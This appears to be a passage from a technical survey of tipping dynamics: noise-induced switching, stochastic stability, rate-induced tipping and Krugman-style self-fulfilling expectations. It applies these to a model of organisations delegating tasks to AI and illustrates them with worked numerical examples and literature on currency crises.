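The timing of ice ages is also hard to explain by noise alone. Ashwin and colleagues describe an earlier model in which random weather moves the climate between a warm and a cold state about every 100,000 years, which matches the observed average. But the chance of a switch in such a model does not depend on the time since the last one, so the intervals would be very irregular, and the model does not explain why the record shows a periodic pattern.

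The barrier can also stay the same while the disturbances grow. In the example, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.3 shortens the mean wait from 13,000 to 1,150 and increases the variance by 44%, while the autocorrelation hardly changes. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) reports this combination in stock markets. Daily data on the Dow Jones index over 115 years contained sixteen episodes of strongly rising variability. Five came before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, four before lesser crises, and seven before no known crisis. Autocorrelation showed no strong trend before any of the crashes.

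They infer that growing disturbances probably caused the crashes. The data fit this well, but variance would also rise with σ in a market with only one stable state, so the result is clearer evidence against an approaching fold than for an escape over a barrier. Rising variance is also an imprecise forecast, since the lead times ranged from three months to five years.

With very strong noise, a system may cross back and forth between states well before any fold, which ecologists call *flickering*. According to *Flickering as an early warning signal*, critical slowing down is then no longer relevant, and the paper examines flickering itself as a warning. Brief visits to the other state reveal that it exists. But a single autocorrelation computed across repeated crossings mixes recovery within a state with the much slower switching between states, which reflects how long the system stays in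 each one.

### Mistakes in coordination games

In coordination games, noise means that people occasionally choose against their incentives, and myopic players can leave a shared convention only through such errors. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added random "mutations" to a model in which a finite group of players gradually adopts whichever strategy currently does better. The mutations never stop, so the group eventually leaves every convention, but it leaves some far sooner than others.

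Suppose 20 actors are all in the old state, and each prefers to switch once at least 40% of the group has switched. If eight deviate at the same time, the rest then prefer to switch too. To undo the change, the switched share must fall below 40%, which takes 13 simultaneous deviations. If each actor deviates independently with probability 1% per period, the probability of eight deviations in one period is about 1 in 10¹¹, and the probability of 13 is less than 1 in 10²¹. In the long run, the group therefore spends almost all its time in the switched state.

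A state is *stochastically stable* if the system spends almost all of its time there as the error probability goes to zero. Kandori and colleagues find that in two-player, two-strategy games where both conventions are strict equilibria, the *risk-dominant* convention is stochastically stable. This is the convention an actor would choose if they expected each other actor to pick either option with equal probability. In the example, switching is risk-dominant because the threshold is below 50%. Everyone might still be better off in the old state, because risk dominance also depends on what an actor gets when others choose differently, not only on the payoffs when everyone chooses the same option.

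The economist Peyton Young reached a similar result in a model where players respond to what they remember of earlier rounds and sometimes make mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes how, as mistakes become rarer, the system spends almost all its time in a subset of the possible conventions.

Switching between equilibria by mistake follows the same logic as Kramers' formula. If a switch requires m actors to deviate at once, and each does so by mistake with probability ε, the probability of the switch is roughly proportional to ε^m, or exp(−m · ln(1/ε)). The number of mistakes m corresponds to the height of the barrier, and a smaller ε corresponds to weaker noise.

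This way of selecting an equilibrium has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that mistakes are equally common in both states. If actors in the switched state deviated with probability 10% instead of 1%, the 13 deviations needed to go back would be about 350 times as likely as the 8 needed to switch, and the prediction would reverse. Second, an event with a probability of 1 in 10¹¹ per period takes on the order of a hundred billion periods to occur, and the payoffs will surely have changed by then. Stochastic stability identifies the convention that would prevail if the game went on forever, which may be of little use for predicting the next decade.

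The economist Glenn Ellison showed that local interaction can greatly shorten the wait. If the 20 actors are arranged in a circle and each responds only to its two immediate neighbours, one switched neighbour is enough to make an actor switch, because half of its neighbours exceeds the 40% threshold. When two adjacent actors deviate together, each gives the other a reason to stay switched, and the actors on either side join them at the next opportunity. The change then spreads around the whole circle.

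Some adjacent pair deviates together with a probability of about 0.2% per period, so the mean wait is around 500 periods. The process works less well in reverse, because two adjacent actors who revert each still have one switched neighbour and soon switch again. A large barrier for the whole group can thus consist of small local ones, provided that each local group can sustain the new choice. An average over the whole group would show little about how close the group was to switching.

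### Independent and common disturbances

In the group of 20 who all watch one another, independent mistakes would practically never cause a switch. If a period were one day, the mean wait would be about 240 million years. Larger groups are even more stable because independent deviations cancel out. Doubling the size of the group roughly squares the probability of a switch.

Now suppose that each period there is a 1% chance of a public signal that all 20 actors follow. Each actor deviates about as often as before, but they deviate together. The group switches when the signal first appears, after 100 periods on average. Even a signal with a one-in-a-million chance per period would cause a switch almost 100,000 times as often as independent mistakes would.

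The same distinction determines what σ can represent in the shared model. If the only randomness came from organisations' independent choices, the noise when the share x is near 6% would be σ ≈ √(2δx(1 − x)/N), where N is the number of organisations. For N = 10,000 this is about 0.003. A σ of 0.05 would correspond to only about 45 independent organisations. Random disturbances can therefore tip a large population only in two cases. In the first, many members experience the same disturbance, such as a cyberattack that disables a widely used tool or a sudden change in price. In the second, the population consists of small clusters, like the neighbourhoods on Ellison's circle.

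*Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that the standard analysis can give unrealistic results when groups of players can act together. Counting mistakes one at a time overstates the barrier for such groups.

A cyberattack changes what each organisation gains from delegating, so even a myopic organisation may respond to it. The public signal changes no payoff (economists call such a signal a sunspot), so it gives an organisation a reason to move only if that organisation expects others to move too. The calculation above assumed that everyone follows the signal, and treating the signal as a random disturbance with a given probability cannot explain why they would.

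## Rate-induced tipping

A system can also leave its stable state while that state continues to exist and nothing disturbs the system. This happens when changing conditions move the state faster than the system can follow. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, illustrate this with a ball in a valley that moves but keeps its shape. If the valley moves slowly, the ball stays near the bottom. At higher speeds, the ball rides further up the trailing wall. If the valley moves fast enough, the ridge passes underneath the ball, which then rolls down the far side.

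### A stable state that moves

The standard example comes from Ashwin and colleagues:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

Here λ is an outside condition that rises at a constant speed ρ, and μ is a fixed positive number. For any fixed λ, the stable state is x = −λ − √μ and the threshold is x = −λ + √μ. A rise in λ lowers both by the same amount, so they stay 2√μ apart. The recovery rate also stays at 2√μ, and the stable state exists for every value of λ.

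To see what the motion does, measure the system's position relative to the moving landscape, y = x + λ. Since λ rises at speed ρ,

dy/dt = y² − (μ − ρ).

If ρ is below μ, this equation has a stable steady state at y = −√(μ − ρ). The system then trails the moving state at a constant distance, and small disturbances decay at the rate κ = 2√(μ − ρ). The threshold in the moving frame is at y = +√(μ − ρ). The steady state and the threshold merge when ρ reaches μ. If ρ exceeds μ, the equation has no steady state, so the system cannot keep up and x moves permanently away from the moving stable state.

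With μ = 1 the numbers are as follows.

| Speed ρ | Distance behind the stable state | Recovery rate κ | Autocorrelation of readings 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The critical speed is 1 because the system can't return to the stable state any faster than that. At a distance g behind the stable state, it moves back at speed 2g − g², which peaks at 1 when g = 1 and then falls as the system nears the threshold. If the stable state moves faster than 1, the gap therefore keeps growing.

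For slow drift, Ashwin and colleagues approximate the lag as the speed of the stable state divided by the recovery rate. At ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.25, close to the true 0.29. The threshold is 2 units from the stable state, so extrapolating the approximation to faster drift would imply that the system tolerates speeds up to 4, four times the true limit. Someone who did this would overestimate the safe speed even if they had measured recovery under fixed conditions and knew exactly where the threshold was.

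### A gradual and a sudden rise in speed

Suppose the speed rises slowly from 0 to 1. The recovery rate then falls from 2 to 0 along a square-root curve, as it does before a fold, because there is a fold in the moving frame. An observer who subtracts the trend from the record would see autocorrelation and variance rise. Ashwin and colleagues therefore expect similar methods to predict this kind of tipping, but they warn against calling it bifurcation tipping. The stable state still exists at every λ, but the system can no longer follow it.

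Suppose instead that λ is constant for a long time and then starts rising at speed 2. Until then, the recovery rate is 2 and has no trend. After that, dy/dt = y² + 1, and the system moves from y = −1 to y = 0, where disturbances stop shrinking, in about 0.8 time units. One recovery time is 0.5 units, so the recovery rate falls to zero in less than two recovery times. If the speed jumps only to 1.1, the same change takes about 4 units, or eight recovery times. Recovery slows during these 4 units, but the record is far too short to estimate an autocorrelation.

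Rate-induced tipping can give a clear warning when the rate of change of λ increases slowly, but it gives almost none when that rate increases suddenly. The history of the rate cannot be inferred from the level of λ.

### Indicators during a temporary rush

Most real changes do not continue forever at a constant or slowly increasing speed. Ritchie and Sieber used the same equation with μ = 1 but let λ rise from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at time 0. For this path the critical peak speed is 3 instead of 1, because the fast phase ends before the gap has grown too large. They chose a peak speed of about 2.8, slightly too slow to tip the system on its own. The speed then exceeds 1 for only about 1.2 time units.

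With weak noise added, about 36% of runs escaped. Strictly speaking, noise and rate caused these transitions together, because the movement brought the system close to the threshold and the noise then pushed some runs across it.

Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the usual indicators, autocorrelation and variance, can still give some forewarning of escape, although Ashwin and colleagues had argued that there was no reason to expect them to work when the stable state does not lose stability. In Ritchie and Sieber's calculation, autocorrelation had only just begun to increase at time 0, when λ was moving fastest, and variance increased noticeably only after that. But the escapes also came late, and were most frequent at about time 1.5. Weaker noise delays the escapes longer, because runs linger near the threshold before they leave.

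This result is weaker in practice than it may sound, because the indicators begin to rise only about three recovery times before escapes peak. Ritchie and Sieber also calculated both indicators from the probability distribution of all possible runs, which is equivalent to observing infinitely many copies of the system. An observer with a single record would need a window much longer than 1.5 time units to estimate either statistic, and most of the readings in that window would come from before the rush. The calculation also includes runs that are already escaping, which inflates the indicators. Ritchie and Sieber found that varying how many of these runs they included changed the size of the rise but not when it began.

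Researchers are still looking for better early warning indicators. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) compares autocorrelation and variance with newer measures on both kinds of tipping. For rate-induced tipping, it includes a measure designed to account for changing external conditions.

### When speed can matter at all

Not every system can tip in this way. If λ in the prototype rises by 1.5 in total, the threshold moves from +1 to −0.5. Even if the rise is instantaneous, the system is still at −1, on the safe side of the threshold, and it moves to the new stable state. If λ rises by 3, the threshold moves to −2, and a system left behind at −1 is on the wrong side.

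A state is *basin unstable* for a given change in conditions if its old position lies outside the basin of attraction of its new position. In the prototype, this requires a rise of more than 2. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping phenomena and points of no return in ecosystems*, introduced the concept for steady states as a test that requires knowing only how the system behaves under fixed conditions. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain that the system tracks its moving state if the change is slow enough and ends up outside the basin if the change is fast enough, so there must be at least one critical speed in between. Basin instability therefore guarantees that some path of outside conditions would tip the system, but the critical speed still has to be worked out for each path.

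Their example from nature is a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. If growing conditions for plants improve slowly and grazers' mortality rises along with them, the grazers persist and even increase slightly. If the same change happens quickly, they die out. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, who studied the same model, describe the feedback behind this. Rabbits eat more when plants grow faster, as long as the plants are small, but they avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators and cannot reach the tops of tall plants. When growth speeds up gradually, the grazers multiply in time to keep the plants short. When it speeds up suddenly, the plants outgrow them, the grazers go hungry, and with fewer grazers the plants grow taller still. Plants and grazers could coexist under the final conditions, but their population levels from before the change lie outside that state's basin of attraction.

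The human example is the English electricity grid after the World Cup semi-final of 1990. Operators had prepared for the high demand that follows a big match. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the operators had not planned for extra time and penalties, and when the match ended, demand rose too fast for them to react. The country narrowly avoided a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the limiting factor was the speed of the rise, not its peak.

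The anecdote alone doesn't establish this, since they give no measurements of how close the grid came to failing or what a slower rise would have done. Their grid model shows the mechanism is possible. The model grid keeps its voltage when demand rises slowly, but three faster rises to the same level end in a blackout, even though demand never crosses the level at which the normal state would vanish. If demand falls back fast enough after the peak, the model grid recovers.

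Slowing a change can sometimes cause tipping, and so can reversing it too quickly. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016), in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, construct a system that tips only at intermediate speeds. The system follows its stable state if conditions change slowly, and if they change very fast, they pass through the dangerous range before it has moved much. Ritchie and colleagues also describe *return tipping*, in which a system safely approaches a fold but tips when conditions go back too quickly. This can happen if the state is basin unstable for the reverse change.

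A single critical speed is a feature of fairly simple systems. In Ashwin and colleagues' model of the Earth's energy balance, the climate recovers when the speed parameter is 0.18 per year but not when it is 0.19. Hastings and colleagues note that if a system normally fluctuates, either in a regular cycle or chaotically, there is instead a range of speeds at which only some starting points lead to tipping. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, show that the boundary between speeds that tip a system and speeds that do not can be a fractal, with the two kinds interleaved at every scale. Their examples include a forced pendulum. Quoting a single safe speed would be misleading in such cases.

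### Why the shared model cannot tip this way

In the shared model, the low stable state and the threshold move towards each other as z rises. At z = 0.459 they are at about 4% and 62%, and at the fold they meet at 20%. Every low state is therefore below 20%, and every threshold is above it.

Suppose z jumps from 0.459 to 0.57, just short of the fold. The low state is now at about 14% and the threshold at about 27%. The actual share is still 4%, so it lags behind the new low state, but on the side away from the threshold. It climbs towards 14% and stops there. A faster rise in z only leaves the share further below the threshold, which it never reaches. The same holds for any path of z that stays below the fold, even one that rises and falls repeatedly.

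This is an instance of a theorem by Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek. They call a path *forward basin-stable* if each position of the stable state lies in the basins of all its later positions, and prove that a system with a single state variable then ends up at its moving stable state, however fast the path is followed. Ritchie and colleagues illustrate this with the usual diagram of a fold, where the stable state and the threshold approach each other and speed does not cause tipping. Rate-induced tipping becomes possible when they tilt the diagram so that both move in the same direction, because the threshold can then overtake the system's old position.

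### A safeguard that responds slowly

The immunity disappears once something that protects the low state needs time to adjust. Suppose that when AI systems improve, people also learn new skills, and organisations build up the capacity to oversee AI and raise the standards it must meet. These responses make delegation less attractive relative to keeping the task with people. Call their combined effect w, so that an organisation's advantage from delegating becomes z − w + βx − c. Let w move towards a full offset of the rise in z since the start, z₀, at the rate ε:

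dw/dt = ε · (z − z₀ − w).

Full offset is a strong assumption, and w might even fall if skills erode when people delegate. But the assumption makes the effect of speed easy to isolate. For any fixed z, however high, w eventually catches up and the *effective conditions* z − w return to z₀, so no level of AI capability removes the low state or moves it permanently. Without the safeguard, any lasting rise of z past 0.578 tips the share, however slow the rise.

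If z rises at a steady speed ρ, the safeguard trails behind by ρ/ε in the long run. (This is the rule that the lag equals speed divided by recovery rate, and here it is exact.) Effective conditions then settle at z₀ + ρ/ε. The low state survives only if this is below the fold, so for a long ramp the critical speed is

ρ = ε · (0.578 − z₀).

With z₀ = 0.459 and ε = 0.5 per year, the critical speed is just under 0.06 per year. At 0.05 per year, z could rise indefinitely while the share stayed between 11% and 12%. Slightly above the critical speed, the ramp must last a long time to tip the share. At about 0.065 per year, effective conditions end up 0.01 past the fold, where the share takes roughly two decades to reach 50%.

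The same total change can have opposite outcomes depending on its speed. If z rises by 0.4 over ten years, effective conditions never exceed 0.54 and the share returns to 4% afterwards. If the whole rise happens at once, the share passes 50% within about two and a half years, before the safeguard has fully adjusted. It then settles at 91%, even though effective conditions are back at 0.459 by then. After a sudden rise of 0.35, the share peaks at about 29% and then falls back. The low state is therefore basin unstable for a rise of 0.4 but not for one of 0.35. The figures in this example are illustrations calculated from the shared model with δ = 1 per year.

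The share stays high in this example because both stable states exist at 0.459. If z₀ were 0.4, a ramp faster than about 0.09 per year would also drive the share up, but no high state would exist once the ramp ended and the safeguard caught up, so the share would eventually fall back. Feudel (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate*, stresses that rate-induced tipping does not require two stable states and can consist of a large excursion. Ritchie and Sieber give peat soils as an example. The soil has one stable state at any fixed temperature, but in a model, warming faster than a critical rate triggers a sharp release of carbon.

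If the safeguard offset only 80% of each rise in z, even a slow rise would eventually bring effective conditions to the fold, after z had risen by about 0.6. This would be ordinary bifurcation tipping. A faster ramp would only make the system cross the fold at a lower z. In practice, the boundary between bifurcation and rate-induced tipping may therefore depend on how much of the change the safeguard offsets.

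### Slowing in a short time

In this example, the fast part of the system tips. The share responds to effective conditions within a year or so, and when these pass 0.578, it crosses the same fold as in bifurcation tipping. The full system of share and safeguard has no fold as z rises. Ashwin and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a fast variable crosses a fold while the whole system's steady state remains stable for every fixed value of the outside condition.

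Because the share crosses a fold, its recovery slows down beforehand. Whether this is easy to see again depends on how the speed changes. If ρ increases over many decades, effective conditions rise slowly with it, and an observer with a long record might notice the share's recovery rate falling. The rate is about 0.75 per year at ρ = 0, 0.65 at 0.02, 0.49 at 0.04 and 0.36 at 0.05, and then drops to zero just below 0.06.

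If z has been constant and suddenly starts rising at 0.1 per year, effective conditions pass the fold after 1.8 years. The share of organisations that delegate lags a little, and disturbances to it stop shrinking after almost four years, when it is only about 16%. It passes 50% after about seven years. Yearly autocorrelation rises from 0.47 to 1 during the first four years, but an estimate from four yearly readings would have a standard error of around 0.4.

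Monthly readings would not help much, because the record would still cover only a few recovery times. They would give about 46 data points, but the autocorrelation between successive months rises only from 0.94 to 1, which is barely more than the standard error of about 0.05.

Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, find something similar in a different arrangement, in which a slow system's tipping pushes a faster system past its fold. Even if the original pressure built up over a very long time, useful warnings for the faster system typically appear only on a timescale comparable to the slow system's transition. In both cases, the length of the warning depends on how quickly the conditions acting on the fast part change.

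In the safeguard example, the most informative quantity would be the gap between the rise in z and the safeguard, z − z₀ − w. The gap starts to widen as soon as the ramp begins, and the low state vanishes when the gap reaches 0.119. An analyst could track it without estimating autocorrelation, but would need to measure AI capability and people's capacity to respond to it separately, and to know roughly where the fold lies.

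## How self-fulfilling expectations move a group between equilibria

If people expect one another to switch, that expectation can be self-fulfilling. The economist Paul Krugman worked out the conditions for this in *History vs. Expectations* (1989), later published in a journal as *History versus Expectations* (1991). He studied an economy with two possible long-run outcomes and asked whether its starting point or people's beliefs about the future would determine which one occurred.

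### Two sectors and a cost of moving

Workers in this economy produce one of two goods, and the country sells both at fixed world prices. In the first sector a worker always earns 1. In the second, everyone becomes more productive as more people work there. If x is the share of workers in the second sector, its wage is

1 + β(x − x*),

where β measures complementarity and x* is the share at which both sectors pay the same. If nobody works in the second sector, its wage is below 1 and nobody wants to be the first to join. If everybody works there, its wage is above 1 and nobody wants to leave. Both situations are equilibria.

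In the traditional account, which goes back to Alfred Marshall, workers drift towards whichever sector currently pays more. The share x* is then a threshold, and history determines the outcome. Krugman pointed out that workers would drift slowly only if moving were costly. But someone who pays to move cares about future wages, which depend on where other workers go, so workers would have to forecast one another's moves. If moving cost nothing, all workers would go at once to the sector where they expected the others to be, and the starting point would not matter.

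He therefore made moving costly. A flow of workers dx/dt costs the economy (1/2γ)(dx/dt)² per year, which means that each additional mover costs (dx/dt)/γ. A larger γ makes movement cheaper and faster. Workers move until this cost equals q, the value today of being in the second sector instead of the first:

dx/dt = γq, where q(t) = ∫ exp(−θ(u − t)) · β(x(u) − x*) du, with u running from t to infinity.

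The discount rate θ is also the interest rate in his model. Like any asset, a place in the second sector has to earn that rate, through the current wage gap and any rise in its own value:

θq = β(x − x*) + dq/dt.

History fixes the starting value of the share x, which can change only gradually because a sudden jump would require an infinite flow of movers and an infinite cost. The value q can jump because it consists entirely of expectations, so history does not fix its starting value. If workers come to believe today that the second sector will fill up over the next ten years, q rises today, much as a stock price rises on good news.

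### The overlap

Write y for the distance x − x*. Differentiating dy/dt = γq and substituting for dq/dt gives a single equation,

d²y/dt² − θ · dy/dt + βγy = 0.

Solutions of the form exp(pt) require p² − θp + βγ = 0, so the roots are

p = [θ ± √(θ² − 4βγ)]/2.

If θ² > 4βγ, both roots are real and positive. All paths then lead away from x* without circling it, and a group that starts below x* can only end with everyone in the first sector. If θ² < 4βγ, the roots are complex, and the paths swing around x* in growing oscillations. A path that ends with everyone in the second sector may then have started below x*. For a range of starting shares, either outcome can come about if people expect it. Krugman called this range the *overlap*. It exists if and only if

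θ² < 4βγ.

A high discount rate rules out an overlap because people who care little about the future give little weight to what others will do in it. With weak complementarity, other people's moves have little effect on anyone's wage. Slow adjustment also makes history more likely to determine the outcome, since wages stay near their present level for a long time whatever people believe. In Krugman's numerical example, β = 1, θ = 0.1 and x* is half the workforce, so the overlap vanishes at γ = 0.0025.

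The width of the overlap also depends on how a path ends. Krugman kept q positive after everyone had arrived in the second sector, because he compared a worker there with one who stayed behind forever. But once workers stop moving, the last worker could follow at no cost, so by then the advantage of having moved earlier must be zero. Kyoji Fukao and Roland Bénabou corrected this in *History Versus Expectations: A Comment* (1993). Their correction leaves the condition for an overlap unchanged but makes the overlap narrower. At γ = 0.01 in the example, the width is 16 percentage points instead of 30.

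Krugman called the explicit width "an algebraic nightmare", but the corrected ending makes it simple. On a path that arrives at x = 1 with q = 0, the previous moment at which q was zero lies half an oscillation earlier. During that half-oscillation, which takes 2π/√(4βγ − θ²) years, the distance from x* grows by a factor of exp(πθ/√(4βγ − θ²)). Working backwards from both ends gives

width = exp(−πθ/√(4βγ − θ²)),

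as a share of the workforce. The following values are illustrations worked out from this formula for Krugman's β, θ and x*.

| Speed of adjustment γ | Overlap | Years from one edge to the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | none | – |
| 0.005 | 48% to 52% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 42% to 58% | 36 |
| 0.05 | 26% to 74% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 14% to 86% | 6 |

Just above the critical γ, the overlap is so narrow that history still determines the outcome in almost every case. An economy that starts at 40% can reach the second sector through expectations at γ = 0.05 but not at γ = 0.01.

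The paths to the two outcomes form interlocking spirals on a plot of x and q. Near x*, a group could in principle reverse direction several times before settling, each time because everyone expected it to. Krugman advised against overemphasizing these cycles, since random paths allow stranger behavior.

### A move on a random date

Suppose γ = 0.05 and 40% of workers are in the second sector. They earn 0.9, while everyone else earns 1. Workers who responded only to current wages would start leaving. Krugman described an equilibrium in which nobody moves, even though everyone can see the wage gap. In it, q is zero, and all workers believe it has the same probability λ each year of jumping to a higher value, q̂, which starts a general move into the second sector.

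Workers stay put only if the chance of this jump exactly makes up for the lower wage:

λq̂ = β(x* − x).

With the corrected ending, q̂ is about 1.2, or a little over a year's wage in the first sector. The wage gap is 0.1, so λ has to be about 8.3% per year, which makes the average wait for the jump 12 years. After the jump, workers start moving at 6% of the workforce per year. They pass the 50% mark after about a year and a half, and within ten years the first sector is empty. World prices, technology and the cost of moving don't change throughout.

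The move can follow a complete standstill only if its date comes as a surprise, even though people have the right idea of how likely it is. Suppose everyone knew that the move would start on 1 March. The cost of moving depends on how many people move at the same time, so a worker who moved on 28 February would pay almost nothing for a position worth 1.2 the next day. Everyone would want to do this, which would bring the move forward to February, and the same reasoning would then bring it forward to January.

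The record looks the same the day before the jump as it does ten years before, with the share at 40% and q at zero. Because λ is constant, an observer at either time would expect to wait another 12 years, and no statistic calculated from the record can justify a shorter estimate. Noise-induced escapes are also roughly memoryless, but an observer may see the state climb towards the threshold before they happen. Here q jumps while x is still at 40%, so the share passes x* only after the move has begun.

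Asking the workers wouldn't help predict when a move will begin either, even though their expectations cause it. A perfect survey would show that they put the chance of a move at the same 8.3% a year until the move began.

Krugman pointed out that a consistent set of beliefs can hold the group still at any share in the relevant range. If an accident moved the share from 40% to 39%, a slightly higher λ could hold it there, with no tendency to return. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would find no recovery from such disturbances, which normally suggests that a stable state is about to disappear. But here recovery would have been absent throughout the record, so its absence would not show that a switch was near.

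The equilibrium is rather contrived, however. λ has to be 3.7% per year at a share of 45%, and about 30% per year at a share of 30%. The further the group is below the threshold, the sooner everyone must expect the move, because the prospect has to offset a larger wage gap. Workers start to leave the second sector if their estimate of λ is a little too low, and start to enter it if their estimate is a little too high. Krugman wrote that most such stochastic stories "seem fairly silly", but that nothing in the model excludes them.

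### Leaving a stable state

The balance need not be so exact when everyone starts in the first sector and the overlap extends to x = 0. Suppose γ is still 0.05 but x* is lowered to 30%. A worker who moved alone would earn 0.7 instead of 1, so the state is stable if workers consider only current earnings. A general move would make a place in the second sector worth about 0.78. Moving early is therefore unattractive if λ is below 0.3/0.78, or about 39% per year, and any probability in that range, including zero, is consistent with nobody moving.

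This is a better example of expectation-driven switching than the standstill at 40%, because the group leaves a stable state. It also makes warnings harder to find. The probability of a move could rise from 1% to 30% per year without any worker changing sector, so x might not show the increased risk. Some workers would start moving early only if the probability rose above 39%.

The economist Kiminori Matsuyama studied this kind of escape in a model of industrialisation in *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium* (1991), which appeared in the same journal issue as Krugman's article. He found that history alone can't in general determine where an economy ends up, and that self-fulfilling expectations often make it possible to leave the pre-industrial state. He distinguished an underdevelopment trap from a situation where a "takeoff" path exists. Krugman credited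 him with noticing the spirals first, in an earlier model where change comes from the succession of generations.

The shared model of delegation has a similar trap. Let every organisation have the same cost of 1, with β = 1, and suppose that every organisation that comes up for review from now on delegates. After u years the share is 1 − (1 − x)exp(−δu). Putting this path into the formula for A gives

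A = z + 1 − (1 − x)(δ + θ)/(2δ + θ).

The expectation fulfils itself if A is at least 1, which requires x ≥ 1 − z(2δ + θ)/(δ + θ). At δ = 1, θ = 0.1 and z = 0.5, expectations can lead to full delegation from any share above 4.5%. By the same reasoning, they can lead to no delegation from any share below 95.5%. Once z exceeds 0.524, they can lead to full delegation even if nobody delegates at first. If organisations respond only to the present, nobody delegates until z reaches 1.

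The state of no delegation is still an equilibrium after z passes 0.524. If organisations expect nobody else to switch, a small disturbance still fades at the rate δ. The change is in the paths that lead far from that state. Matsuyama used *global bifurcation* methods, which deal with such changes, to find out when a trap or a takeoff path exists. An observer who measured only the recovery from small disturbances could not tell whether organisations could leave the trap.

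With different costs, the algebra is less tidy. Near the threshold of the full shared model, the roots are complex if

θ² < 4δ(δ + θ)(βF′ − 1),

where F′ is the slope of F at the threshold. This is the counterpart of Krugman's condition, with the revision rate taking the place of his speed of adjustment. At z = 0.5 and the base values, it holds for any discount rate below 3 per year. An organisation with a discount rate of 3 would value a payoff a year away at only 5% of its present worth, so in practice an overlap around the threshold is almost certain. Whether it extends down to the low state at 6% is a separate question, which the roots at the threshold cannot answer. All these figures are illustrations calculated from the shared model.

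### Sunspots

A group can begin to move together on a random date only if its members notice the same thing at the same time. David Cass and Karl Shell developed a theory of such events, which they called sunspots, in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983). The name recalls William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who believed that real sunspots drove trade cycles by affecting harvests. In Cass and Shell's theory, by contrast, a sunspot is an event that has no effect on resources, technology or tastes and can matter only because people believe it does.

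They showed that such events can affect who gets what even if everyone is rational and markets are competitive. In their model, this can happen when some people cannot insure against the sunspot, for example because they are born after it appears. If everyone could trade in a complete set of insurance markets beforehand, the sunspot would have no effect. A response to an irrelevant event therefore need not be a mistake.

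In Krugman's economy, a sunspot might be a speech or a symbolic date. Suppose x* is 30%, everyone is in the first sector, and a sunspot appears with 5% probability each year. If each worker expects the others to start moving when it appears, moving is the best response, and the sunspot sets off the switch. Similarly, the group of 20 in the coordination game could follow its public signal because each member correctly expected the others to follow it.

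A sunspot can move the economy to a different equilibrium only inside the overlap. At γ = 0.0025 there is no overlap, and a worker below x* who expected everyone to follow the signal would still not gain by moving. So the same speech may move one economy to a different equilibrium and have no effect on another, depending on θ, β and γ. Even inside the overlap, the sunspot may have no effect, because if every worker expects the others to ignore it, each does best to ignore it too. Economists have since tried to get people to coordinate on sunspots in laboratory experiments.

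### The dispute over currency crises

Currency crises are the best-known case in which economists have disagreed about whether expectations caused a sudden switch. A government that *pegs* its currency promises to exchange it at a fixed rate, and may have to sell foreign currency from its reserves to keep that promise. In 1979, Krugman modeled how a peg collapses when the government keeps expanding domestic credit. Reserves fall steadily, so the peg must eventually end, but speculators act before the reserves run out.

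Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, explains the timing with a *shadow exchange rate*, the price foreign currency would have if the government had no reserves left. While this price is below the official one, anyone who bought up the reserves would make a loss. If speculators waited until it was above the official price, they would all make an instant profit, so each would try to buy a moment earlier. The attack therefore comes when the two prices meet. If the higher interest rates after the collapse will reduce the demand for money by 10%, speculators attack while reserves still equal 10% of the money supply, and they buy all the reserves at once.

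In this model, a steady deterioration leads to a sudden collapse that can happen on only one date. Speculators look ahead and act at the same time, but there is no second equilibrium in which the peg survives. A sudden attack therefore does not by itself show that a crisis was self-fulfilling.

Obstfeld argued that this account explains little about the crisis of 1992–93 in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of pegged currencies. Governments with access to world capital markets could borrow reserves, so running out of them was not the main danger. Some countries had weak fundamentals, and he conceded that Italy's public finances were incompatible with a fixed rate in the long run. But the turmoil also put pressure on pegs that had looked sustainable.

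He therefore modelled the government's decision to defend the peg or give it up. In one of his two models, expectations of a devaluation raise interest rates, which makes the government's debt more expensive. Suppose a government owes a year's national income and has to refinance all of it this year. If lenders are sure the currency will lose 10%, they demand about 10 percentage points more interest, and defending the peg would cost the government an extra 10% of national income. It may prefer to devalue, which proves the lenders right. If they had trusted the peg, interest rates would have stayed low and the government would have kept it.

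His second model concerns governments that devalue to protect employment and competitiveness. Obstfeld (1995) later described, in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, how high unemployment can make such a crisis possible, and judged that recent econometric evidence seemed to support the practical importance of these mechanisms. Fundamentals matter here too, because they determine how much economic harm defending the peg would cause and therefore whether a loss of confidence can break it.

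Krugman replied in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* (1996) that deteriorating fundamentals might be enough to explain the crises, even if governments decide as Obstfeld described. If everyone can see that conditions are getting worse and that the peg must eventually fall, nobody wants to hold the currency on the last day before the collapse. Speculators therefore sell earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date until the attack comes at the first date when it can succeed. Expectations then no longer determine whether the peg survives, even in the range of conditions where it could otherwise have survived or fallen.

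This argument is convincing when a country's conditions are clearly worsening. It is much weaker if they may improve before the peg becomes indefensible, because the backward reasoning has to start from a certain collapse. The European crisis could fit either case, since unemployment was rising in several countries but recovery was possible. After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, Krugman himself conceded that he needed multiple equilibria to explain how it had spread.

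### How expectations come to agree

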